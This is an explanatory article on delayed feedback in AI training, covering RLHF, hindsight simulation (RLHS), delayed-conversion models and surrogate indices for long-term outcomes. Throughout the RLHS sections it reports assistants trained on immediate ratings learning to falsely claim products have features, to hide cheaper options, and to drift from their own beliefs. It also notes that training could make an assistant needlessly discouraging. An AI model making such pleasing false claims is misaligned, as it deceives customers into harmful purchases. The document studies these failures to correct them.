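# Delayed feedback and correction loops in training AI systems: the methods and the evidence

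## How reward training works and where delay enters

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, the action receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In commercial use, the reward usually comes from something quick, such as a click, a star rating or a thumbs-up, but the action's benefit or harm may take days or months to appear. Delayed feedback is a signal about an action that arrives some time after it.

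A customer might ask a shopping assistant which of three televisions has 8K resolution. The assistant names two. The customer likes the clear answer, rates the chat highly and orders one. The television arrives a week later and turns out to be 4K. If the developer trains on chat ratings, the false answer has already earned a high reward, and the later discovery does not change it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced almost exactly this behaviour in a simulated shop. They trained small language models on judgements of satisfaction made at the end of each chat, and one model learned to claim 8K resolution for products that lacked it. They then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom dealt with a model trained in this way. Those users rated the chat 3.74 out of 5 on average before they knew how their purchase had turned out, and 2.65 once they knew. Their regret rate, based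 on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 64%. On the study's scale of benefit, where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1, they averaged −0.16, slightly worse than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were simulated and users learned the outcome straight after the first rating, so the figures measure the effect of missing information on a rating and cannot show the effect of owning a product for a week.

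### Policy, return and horizon

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose its next action or answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the other parts of reward training with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the policy receives the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random, and over many attempts the training procedure finds a sensible rule.

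Even this toy has a problem with time in it. Suppose the room stands at 65°F and one step of heating adds one degree. The next reward is 0 whether the heater is on or off, so the whole case for switching it on lies in rewards that come later. Training therefore has to look at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from this moment on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which later rewards count for less:

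$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the thermostat has no incentive to heat a cold room. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% ($0.99^{300}$). At $\gamma = 0.999$ the same reward keeps about 74%.

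The horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards. It can be a hard limit, after which nothing counts, or the gradual fade that a discount factor $\gamma$ produces. For the gradual kind, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the "effective horizon", which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. How much time those steps cover depends on the application. If each step is one post in a feed, a heavy user can get through 300 in a morning, so even a discount factor of 0.99 gives next week's rewards almost no weight. Engineers also keep $\gamma$ below 1 for a purely mathematical reason, which is that it keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and helps the algorithms converge, so not every value of $\gamma$ reflects a considered view of how much the future should count.

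In the extreme case, myopic training, each action is reinforced only for its immediate score. Two of the most widely used kinds of reward training come close to this.

### Assistants and feeds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on human judgements. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements and turns them into a score. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. In the usual set-up, the whole answer counts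 as one action and the next prompt comes from a dataset, so the answer has no influence on what comes next. Developers usually set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, which gives later rewards full weight, but the episode ends with the answer, so there are no later rewards to count. Some developers model whole conversations, but in the standard version an answer's later effects can enter the reward only if the person comparing the answers foresees them.

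Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs that a service shows, mostly rank by predicted reactions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the social network X assembles its main feed. X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, scores each with models that predict how the user will engage with it, removes posts that are old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes in advertisements. The score is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight that the company chooses. In weights published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those two weights alone, a post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.57, and ranks below a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, which scores 0.91. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed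 Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* described that release as the first time a major platform had published such a formula. The current weights are harder to establish, because Bekavac and Mayer found that the parts of X's code that decide ranking are among the least open to inspection. The list of reactions is better documented. For X's newer ranking model, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists likes, replies, shares and long viewing times as positive, and blocks, mutes and reports as negative. The negative reactions are as quick as the positive ones. Such a system need not use reinforcement learning, but the result is still a policy, with a horizon of roughly one post.

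### Three things that "delay" can mean

Sometimes the reward is reported late. Spotify wants its podcast recommendations to lead to lasting listening, so it measures success by a user's engagement over the following 60 days. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impatient Bandits* that a newly released show therefore never has complete data, although new shows are what the system needs to learn about. The developer can wait for the long-term outcome or replace it with a surrogate, which is either a short-term measure or a prediction built from several such measures.

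A different problem arises when an action changes the situations that follow it. This long-horizon effect can occur even when no feedback is late. For example, a language model working as a software agent runs commands and edits files until a task is done. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that such tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns, with one verdict of success or failure at the end. A wrong command at turn 3 can spoil what every later turn has to work with. Even if the verdict arrives as soon as the task ends, the developer still has to work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. Cruder methods give the same penalty to the mistake at turn 3 and the dozens of sound actions after it.

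The television case fits neither description, because the rating was immediate and covered a single answer, with no long chain of actions to untangle. The problem was that the developer asked for the rating too early. A rating given in the chat is foresight feedback, which rests on the evaluator's prediction of the outcome. A rating given after the television is unboxed is hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues emphasize that the assistant's own words help form the prediction, so training can raise a foresight score merely by raising the customer's hopes, but the way the assistant describes the television doesn't change what is in the box.

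Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. *Impatient Bandits* models each day's users as a new set of people. That is a reasonable simplification for studying late reports, but it rules out any effect of one recommendation on how the same listener responds to the next. The method is meant to predict 60-day engagement, not to capture a slow change in someone's taste. Similarly, if the shopping assistant's developer responded to the television complaint by raising the discount factor, training would add up a longer run of thumbs-up ratings, but customers would still have given each one before the relevant product arrived. Asking customers a week later would solve that problem but introduce a reporting delay. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, though Liang and colleagues give another reason for doing so, which is the practical and ethical difficulty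 of exposing real people to real consequences. And if the customer had talked to the assistant for forty turns, a single late rating of the purchase would not show which sentence caused the problem.

### Correction loops

Developers don't have to get the reward right at the first attempt, because they can use a correction loop, a repeated cycle in which a system acts, people or measurements reveal errors, and somebody changes the system or its reward. Lambert's history of the field includes such loops from early on. In a 2017 experiment on Atari games, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of play while the agent was still training, and used those comparisons to keep updating the model that supplied the reward. Meta put its Llama 2 model through five rounds of RLHF, and as of 2026 the leading assistants go through many rounds of training before release.

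A correction loop can change the policy, the reward or the deployed product, and the choice matters a good deal. In the television case, the developer could correct the policy by writing out the true answer, that none of the three sets has 8K, and training the model to give it. This leaves the reward unchanged, so another round of training on chat ratings may well teach the model the false claim again. Correcting the reward means changing what earns a high score, for instance by collecting new comparisons from people who can see the specifications. Correcting the deployed product means changing what customers see, perhaps by withdrawing the new version or showing a specification table beside the chat. This can be the fastest correction, but it leaves the policy and the reward unchanged.

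Training on instant ratings misses effects that appear later, and repeating the training for ten rounds does not fix this. *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert report on recommender design, recommends a much slower check, in which platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for 12 months or more and compare them with everyone else. This is a long version of the A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares the results. The report also observes that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which helps explain why the proposal is needed.

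Many of the errors that these loops have to catch follow Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Facebook is a well-known example. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. He called this pattern natural. The Knight-Georgetown Institute disputes that description, arguing that when a ranking system rewards engagement with attention, the people who make posts learn what to make. If the institute is right, engagement was a poor measure of what users valued, and pursuing it also changed the supply of posts.

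### Four answers and where they part

Researchers and developers have responded to delayed feedback in four main ways. The first is to judge an answer after its real or simulated consequences are known, so that the reward doesn't depend on a guess. The second is to keep the slow outcome as the goal but predict it from early signs, so that learning doesn't have to wait. The third, which advocates of short horizons propose, is to leave the later outcome out of training and reinforce each action immediately, based on a human's judgement of where it is likely to lead. The fourth is to accept that the reward will be wrong at first and correct it repeatedly, which works only if somebody notices the errors and changes the reward in time.

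These approaches can be combined, and often are. Hindsight and short horizons conflict most sharply, because the short-horizon approach relies for safety on the human forecast, which Liang and colleagues regard as the weak point.

The value of handling delay depends on how often early signals mislead. If the version of a service that gets the most clicks in its first week nearly always has the best retention (whether users come back after a stated time), most methods for handling delay are not worth the effort. Where the two differ, it is unclear whether a system can learn from the late signal, because a signal that arrives after 60 days reflects a great many actions and everything else that happened to the user in that time. Longer horizons may also encourage manipulation, because a policy rewarded when a user returns next month is rewarded for anything that brings the user back, including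 changing what the user wants. The later signal may also be the wrong one to use. Someone who opens an app every day for two months may be content or hooked, and a customer who never finds out that the screen is only 4K will still give a good rating in hindsight.

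## The case for judging an answer after its consequences are known

The customer who ended up with a 4K television had rated the chat honestly. The recommended product seemed to fit, and the customer had no reason to doubt it. A week later, the customer would have given a different rating. One way to handle delayed feedback is to train on that later rating, and Liang and colleagues make the fullest case for doing so. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement, so training doesn't have to wait for the real outcome.

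A recommendation does good or harm mainly through what people do after they hear it, so a rating given when the chat ends depends on the rater's forecast of what will happen, which the assistant helps to shape. Because the true answer to many questions is disappointing, the assistant can often get a high score more easily by raising the customer's hopes than by improving the purchase. Asking evaluators to take more care doesn't help much, because someone who wrongly believes that a television has 8K resolution will still give the wrong score, however carefully they weigh everything else.

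Lang and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that RLHF can reward deception when evaluators see only part of an assistant's work. RLHS addresses the case where evaluators can read the whole conversation but don't know what its consequences will be.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide time into a conversation, which ends at step $k$, and a later period in which the person acts. The hindsight value of a course of events $\tau$ is the discounted sum of the rewards in that later period:

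$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the person does, $r$ is the reward according to the person's own preferences, and $N$ is the number of later steps that count. The value is settled once those steps are over, but at the end of the conversation someone still has to forecast it, and who makes the forecast matters a good deal.

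Let $z$ be the person's state of mind at that point, including any beliefs about the products, and let $EU(s, z)$ be the average hindsight value if the world is in state $s$ and the person acts on $z$. The foresight value averages over the states that the person thinks likely, written $b$ for belief:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The expected hindsight value averages over states that come from a world model, which is a model that simulates outcomes:

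$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$P^W$ is the world model's estimate of the actual situation, and $z^W$ is the information behind that estimate. The two formulas differ only in where $s$ comes from. In both, the assistant's words can change $z$ and so change what the person buys, as advice should. In the foresight value, they also change $b$, the person's beliefs about the products, and more favorable beliefs raise the score even if the purchase stays the same. Using the world model prevents this inflation of the score as long as $z^W$ doesn't depend on the conversation. If the world model is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

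The researchers measured benefit on a scale where no purchase scores 0 and an unsuitable purchase scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. In one test case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted to pay as little as possible. Options A and C both had 8K, with A costing \$1,860 and C costing \$1,438. Option B cost \$1,010, but the assistant's information didn't specify its resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

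Assume that B turns out to be 4K. The training data came from simulated customers who visited two shops with the same products and chose the one with the better service, so suppose that one shop's assistant makes the false claim about B and the other shop's assistant correctly recommends C. A customer who believes the claim about B would value the two purchases like this:

| Purchase | Value expected at the end of the chat | Value once the outcome is known |
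|---|---|---|
| B, \$1,010, after the false claim | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| C, \$1,438, after the true answer | 0.70 | 1.00 |

C looks worse at first because the customer thinks a suitable set was available for \$1,010, and 1,010 divided by 1,438 is 0.70. The false claim scores 0.30 higher in the immediate comparison but 2 lower in hindsight.

### What the theory proves

People do not always choose the better option, so the formal analysis assumes an evaluator who prefers the first of two options with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the first option's advantage in value, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the evaluator chooses. With $\beta = 2$, the false claim about B would win about 64% of immediate comparisons but about 2% of those made in hindsight.

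The analysis also assumes that rewards lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that the evaluator sees $N$ steps of what happened after each conversation. A lemma then limits the damage from stopping there. Ignoring everything after step $N$ can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

By the main theorem, the probability that the evaluator prefers one outcome to another lies between the values that result from subtracting this margin from $\Delta$ and adding it to $\Delta$. Ordinary RLHF is the case $N = 0$. As $N$ grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future.

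The margin shrinks exponentially, but it can start very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 198 when $N = 0$ and falls below 0.1 only after about 756 steps. A television purchase needs one step, because the only reward comes when the television arrives. For career advice, an evaluator might have to see a very long stretch of simulated life before the guarantee was useful.

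The theorem has a narrower scope than the case for RLHS. It assumes an evaluator who values the observed outcomes correctly apart from random errors, and its margin has no term for simulation errors. It fits delayed real feedback at least as well as simulated feedback, and in a 2024 version of the work Liang and colleagues described gaining hindsight by "simply delaying human feedback". They also claim that simulated outcomes are sufficient and can even come from the assistant's own world model, a claim that rests on the definition of expected hindsight value.

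The television example shows how this works. Suppose the world model cannot determine whether B has 8K and assigns a probability $q$ that it does, whatever the assistant told the customer. Buying B then has an expected value of $2q - 1$. Buying C has an expected value of about $1 - 0.3q$, since C is the cheapest suitable set unless B is suitable too. At $q = 0.5$, B scores 0 and C scores 0.85, so recommending C earns the higher score. The simulation is wrong about B half the time, but it still rewards the right recommendation, and the assistant cannot raise $q$ by praising B.

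By the same calculation, this protection fails if $q$ is above about 0.87, because buying B then scores higher. At $q = 0.95$, B is worth 0.90 and C only 0.72, and the surest way to sell B to someone who insists on 8K is to say that it has 8K. A world model that overrates a product can therefore make a false claim rewarding again, because the assistant can still gain by changing what the customer buys, even though it gains nothing by changing the forecast. Even with a perfect world model, a lie would be rewarded if it led the customer to a better product than the truth would have, since hindsight value rewards honesty only where honest advice produces good outcomes.

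### The experiments

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each product, restaurant or course had eight attributes, and the description of each attribute was good, bad or missing. In the shop, the customer couldn't see these attributes and had to ask. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the purchases and gave the feedback. This produced 11,000 comparisons for each assistant. The researchers then tested each trained assistant on 1,200 further shopping scenarios.

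The researchers used two training methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the assistant writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers also varied how much the simulated customer learned about the outcome. The customer gets limited information under partial hindsight, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, and full information under oracle hindsight.

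These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings on a normalised scale:

| Training | Customer rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, and those customers gave ratings close to the maximum. With immediate feedback, PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, plausibly because an assistant trained with PPO keeps writing new answers and so has more chances to find claims that please customers. Partial hindsight raised the average above zero with both methods, though 0.18 is still a modest score when the best purchase earns 1.

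The last row of the table shows a test of the claim about inaccurate simulations. The researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a small loss compared with the gain of more than 0.8 over immediate feedback.

The study of 200 people gives the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated customers. Half of them, the disappointed group described in the previous section, interacted with a Llama-3-8B model trained by DPO on immediate feedback. The other half interacted with the same model trained by DPO on partial hindsight. The hindsight group's average rating was 3.69 at first and 3.71 once they knew the outcome, while the immediate-feedback group's fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Average utility was 0.43 in the hindsight group and −0.16 in the immediate-feedback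 group, and the regret rates were 23% and 64%.

Users who gave the hindsight model a high immediate rating were more likely to have made a good purchase, and the correlation was statistically significant. The researchers found no significant correlation among users of the model trained on immediate feedback. An immediate rating may therefore be a fair measure of an assistant that has not been trained to maximise it, as Goodhart's law would predict.

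The p-values are very small, but the sample of conversations was narrow. The study used ten scenarios, with ten people per model in each, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with pre-written answers. The ten people who saw the same model in the same scenario were therefore mostly reacting to the same text. The study measures people's reactions well but samples each model's behaviour only ten times. Still, the results consistently favoured hindsight across the ten scenarios.

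A separate study checked the simulated customer against real people. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people compared two shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. Even if the true rate of agreement with the majority were 85%, the model would match all ten about one time in five. Comparing it with the majority also hides disagreement among individuals.

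### Effects outside the shop

If training on immediate ratings teaches a model to make pleasing claims, the habit might spread to other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested this with TrustLLM, a set of benchmarks for trustworthiness, comparing the original Llama-3-8B with versions trained by RLHF and RLHS. The average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. On question answering alone, the scores were 0.41, 0.38 and 0.52. On a privacy test made up of requests for people's email addresses, the original model refused 62% of requests, compared with 58% after RLHF and 71% after RLHS.

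Other changes were smaller. Sycophancy, measured as how far answers shift to match a user's stated preference, went from 0.685 to 0.700 with RLHF and to 0.667 with RLHS. Multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, with RLHF slightly above the original model (0.50 against 0.49). The scores come without error bars, so the small differences could be noise, but the gains in question answering and privacy are harder to dismiss. The reason for those gains is less clear. A shopping assistant that admits it doesn't know a television's resolution has learned something about missing information but nothing about other people's email addresses, though a general increase in caution would explain both gains.

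### The limits of simulated outcomes

In the shopping experiment, an evaluator with the television's full specifications could have caught the false claim about its resolution during the chat, without a simulated future. The experiment therefore cannot separate the value of hindsight from the value of a better-informed evaluator. Hindsight could in principle help more when nobody knows the outcome in advance, such as whether a course will lead to a job, but the world model lacks that information too. RLHS has its clearest advantage between these cases, when nobody can look up the outcome but a model not exposed to the sales talk can predict it better than a customer who heard it.

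When outcomes are uncertain, simulation has one advantage over waiting for the real result, which is that a simulator can run the same decision many times and average out the luck. A real customer experiences only one outcome, and it may be bad even if the advice was good.

What the evaluator learns matters as much as when they learn it. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought it and had no way to find out about B. The purchase scores 0.81 on the utility scale (770 divided by 950), but the customer sees a dishwasher that meets the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight can still encourage an assistant to conceal or misstate prices. Oracle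 hindsight would reveal the better option, but it is less realistic because few people research products they didn't buy.

Customers who buy nothing are an extreme case because, in the human study, they received no new information before giving their second rating. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that no television has 8K, the customer loses a purchase worth up to 1 on the scale, and the later rating does not reflect that loss. Partial hindsight is thus much better at catching false promises than at catching needless discouragement. Training on it could make an assistant too cautious, and average utility would show the damage only as a score closer to zero.

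Feedback in RLHS still depends on the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a charming manner can earn the assistant some credit however the purchase turns out. This probably matters little in the shop, where the customer can easily tell if a feature is missing. When the results of advice are mixed or ambiguous, though, the assistant could influence how the customer interprets them. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that people value outcomes correctly.

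If the assistant's own model is used to simulate outcomes, the simulation may repeat the assistant's errors. How serious this is depends on whether the assistant can no longer tell what is true or has merely stopped reporting it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a follow-up on the RLHF-trained shopping models, controlling what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked a feature, RLHF raised the share of answers claiming the feature was present from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The team also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the training had mainly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed.

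That result helps explain why a small model can simulate the outcomes of its own answers. If the assistant still represents the fact that a television is 4K, a separate query to the same model can bring that fact into the feedback. Simulation is less able to correct an error that the model has learned as fact. If the model has learned that most cheap televisions are 8K, the assistant will make that mistake, the simulated delivery will confirm it, and the customer who receives the real television will be the first to discover it.

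Each conversation in these experiments also leads to a single decision with a result that can be stated briefly. Liang and colleagues list long, multi-stage processes as a limitation, and propose simulations that change with the user and the situation. They expect the method to improve with better models, since a stronger world model gives evaluators better-grounded outcomes. But a stronger assistant would also be better at finding the cases that the simulator overrates. Experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter assistants cannot settle which effect would outweigh the other in much larger ones. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication, and *Machine Bullshit* shares most of its authors and some of its models with the original work.

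### Using real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but developers have to collect them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built BITE, a browser extension intended to collect them during everyday use. It detects conversations with an AI assistant about nine kinds of decision, including travel, shopping and job applications, and prompts the user to rate the assistant on six qualities. It then checks for a related event. After a conversation about holiday destinations, for instance, a booking confirmation in the user's email triggers a second questionnaire about whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently.

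Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 182 conversations and gave a second judgement on 71 of them. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward, with a p-value of 0.045. Participants said they had changed their minds more because they had checked facts or looked at the options again than because time had passed. This fits the argument for hindsight, but with eight participants and six qualities to compare, one p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. BITE does not train a model, so the study cannot show whether training on later judgements would produce a better assistant.

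About 61% of the conversations produced no second judgement, and these may matter more than the ones in which the judgement changed. Because the extension waits for a related event, it is likely to miss cases in which the advice persuaded somebody to do nothing. The human study of RLHS similarly collected no further feedback from people who bought nothing. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also caution that an event doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, describes the wider problem: companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are also hard to turn into training signals frequent enough to learn from.

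*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gets real hindsight much faster by looking only one turn ahead. A separate model reads the assistant's response and what came next, either the user's reply or the result from a tool such as a search engine. If that next turn reveals something that would have improved the response, the model writes a hint of one to three sentences. (Hindsight credit assignment, the subject of *RELACE* (2026), is a different technique that estimates which of an agent's actions contributed to a result.) One turn can be enough for a programming assistant, because a failed test shows within seconds that the code is wrong. In the television shop, the next message is probably a thank-you, and training on it would bring back the original problem.

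A small number of real outcomes could also be useful for checking the simulator. A few dozen follow-ups are too few to train a language model on, but they would be enough to show that a world model predicts that 95% of unlisted features are present when only half are.

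## The case for predicting slow outcomes from early signs

Suppose a podcast service makes a million recommendations a day and judges each one by how often the listener returns to the show over the next 60 days. By the time the first complete results arrive, the service has made about 60 million recommendations without them. A bigger audience wouldn't shorten the wait, because each complete result would still take 60 days.

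Companies face the same problem when they test product changes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the companies care most about outcomes over quarters or years. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that a company running a year-long test may miss better ideas that come up during the year, and that some users spend the year with the worse version.

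Advertisers were among the first to need a way to estimate a slow outcome from whatever has happened so far.

### Labels that are still pending

An advertiser wants to know the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) gives a delay of up to a month between seeing an ad and buying, and *Display advertising* (2017) gives a range from milliseconds to months. A customer who hasn't bought yet may still buy, so counting every click without a purchase as a failure makes the conversion rate look too low, especially for new ads. Waiting a month makes the labels nearly correct, but the system then learns only from clicks that are at least a month old.

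Chapelle's solution was to model the delay as well as the purchase. Let $p$ be the probability that a click eventually leads to a purchase, and assume that the delays follow an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, so that the mean delay is $1/\lambda$. There are two ways to see no purchase by the time $e$ has elapsed. Either no purchase is coming, which has probability $1-p$, or one is coming but takes longer than $e$, which has probability $p\exp(-\lambda e)$. Adding them gives

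$$P(\text{no purchase by time } e) = 1 - p + p\exp(-\lambda e)$$

If an ad has a conversion rate of 10% and a mean delay of 7 days, the probability of having seen no purchase after a week is $0.9 + 0.1 \times \exp(-1)$, or about 0.937, so the observed conversion rate is 6.3%. After one day it is only 1.3%. A system that compared raw rates would rank yesterday's ad far below an equally good ad from last month.

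The same model gives the probability that a click with no purchase so far will still lead to one. With these numbers, that probability is 8.8% after one day, 3.9% after a week and 0.2% after four weeks. Training can therefore treat an old click without a purchase as an almost certain failure and a recent one as weak evidence of failure.

The system estimates $p$ and $\lambda$ by finding the values that best explain which clicks have led to purchases so far and which have not, in the sense of making those observations most likely. Two groups of clicks show why this is possible. Suppose 6.32% of week-old clicks and 8.65% of two-week-old clicks have led to purchases. In the exponential model, the second figure divided by the first equals $1 + \exp(-7\lambda)$. Here the ratio is 1.368, so $\exp(-7\lambda)$ is 0.368 and the mean delay is 7 days. Dividing 6.32% by $1 - 0.368$ then gives a final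 conversion rate of 10%, even though none of the clicks is more than two weeks old.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the delay model. If customers take 14 days on average to buy a new product but the system assumes 7, the observed rate after a week will be 3.9% and the system will predict a final rate of 6.2%, when the true rate is 10%. Real delays are also often not exponential. They can follow regular cycles and vary from one ad to another, and later researchers have used more flexible curves. A more basic limit is that the model's only early sign is the purchase itself. No event in a subscriber's first week shows for certain whether they will still subscribe a year later, so a company has to combine several weaker signs.

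### The surrogate index

The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index for this kind of outcome, in a 2019 working paper that became a journal article in 2026. As Saito and colleagues set it out, the method needs two sets of data. The first is historical and records each user's background $x$, short-term measures $s$ such as clicks and days active, and the long-term outcome $r$. The company uses it to fit a model $\hat q(x,s)$ that predicts $r$. It then tries the new version of the service in a short experiment and averages the predictions for the $n$ users who received it:

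$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat q(x_i, s_i)$$

Doing the same for the old version and subtracting gives the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose that 80% of people who open an app on at least three days in their first week are still using it a year later, compared with 40% of everyone else. With the old version, half of new users reach three days, so the index predicts that 60% will stay. With the new version, 55% reach three days, so the prediction rises to 62%. After one week, the company can estimate that the new version raises yearly retention by two percentage points.

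This estimate relies on the surrogacy assumption, written $r \perp a \mid x, s$, where $a$ is the system's action. Once the user's background and short-term measures are known, the action must provide no further information about the long-term outcome. In the example, a user who reaches three days must be just as likely to stay under the new version as under the old one. But suppose the new version gets its extra activity from notifications that people find annoying, and only 75% of the users who reach three days stay. Retention then falls by 0.75 points to 59.25%, although the index predicted a gain of two points. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a short-term measure gives the wrong sign for the long-term effect.

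The index can also be wrong when nobody is annoyed. People with a lot of free time may open an app more often and keep it longer. If free time accounts for half of the 40-point gap in the example, persuading busy people to open the app on a third day brings only half the expected benefit, or one point.

Saito and colleagues propose a method with a weaker assumption. They divide the expected outcome into a part that the short-term measures explain and a part that depends on the action itself:

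$$q(x,a,s) = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

Surrogacy is the special case where $h$ is zero. The method estimates the first part by reweighting past outcomes, giving more weight to short-term results that the new version produces more often. It estimates the second part, $h$, with a regression on past actions. In tests on data from a music streaming platform, it predicted the long-term outcomes of real algorithms more accurately than existing practical methods. In simulations, it helped most when surrogacy failed badly and the long-term outcome was noisy. However, $h$ has to be estimated from past recommendations, and there are few of those for a show released this morning.

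### How surrogates perform on real platforms

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often a surrogate would have led Netflix to the right decision. The tests compared 1,098 variants of its personalisation algorithms, and each had run for at least 63 days. The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over the 63 days, and the surrogate predicted it from the same measure over the first 14:

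$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \hat\beta_t Y_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the measure for user $i$ on day $t$. The researchers fitted the weights $\hat\beta_t$ either on the same users' behaviour before the test or on data from a similar test. They call this an auto-surrogate because it predicts a measure from its own early values.

Suppose Netflix launches a variant whenever its effect is positive and statistically significant. Of the variants that qualified on the surrogate after two weeks, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results (the precision). Of those that qualified on the 63-day results, 65% had also qualified on the surrogate (the recall). No variant that qualified on the surrogate had a significantly negative 63-day effect.

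The study also reports that the two readings led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but precision and recall are more useful than this figure. About 79% of the 63-day effects were not significant, so a rule that always reported "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day conclusion about 79% of the time. The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that about 86.5% of the surrogate's readings were not significant. If both shares are right, the readings must have differed for at least 7.5% of variants and agreed for at most 92.5%.

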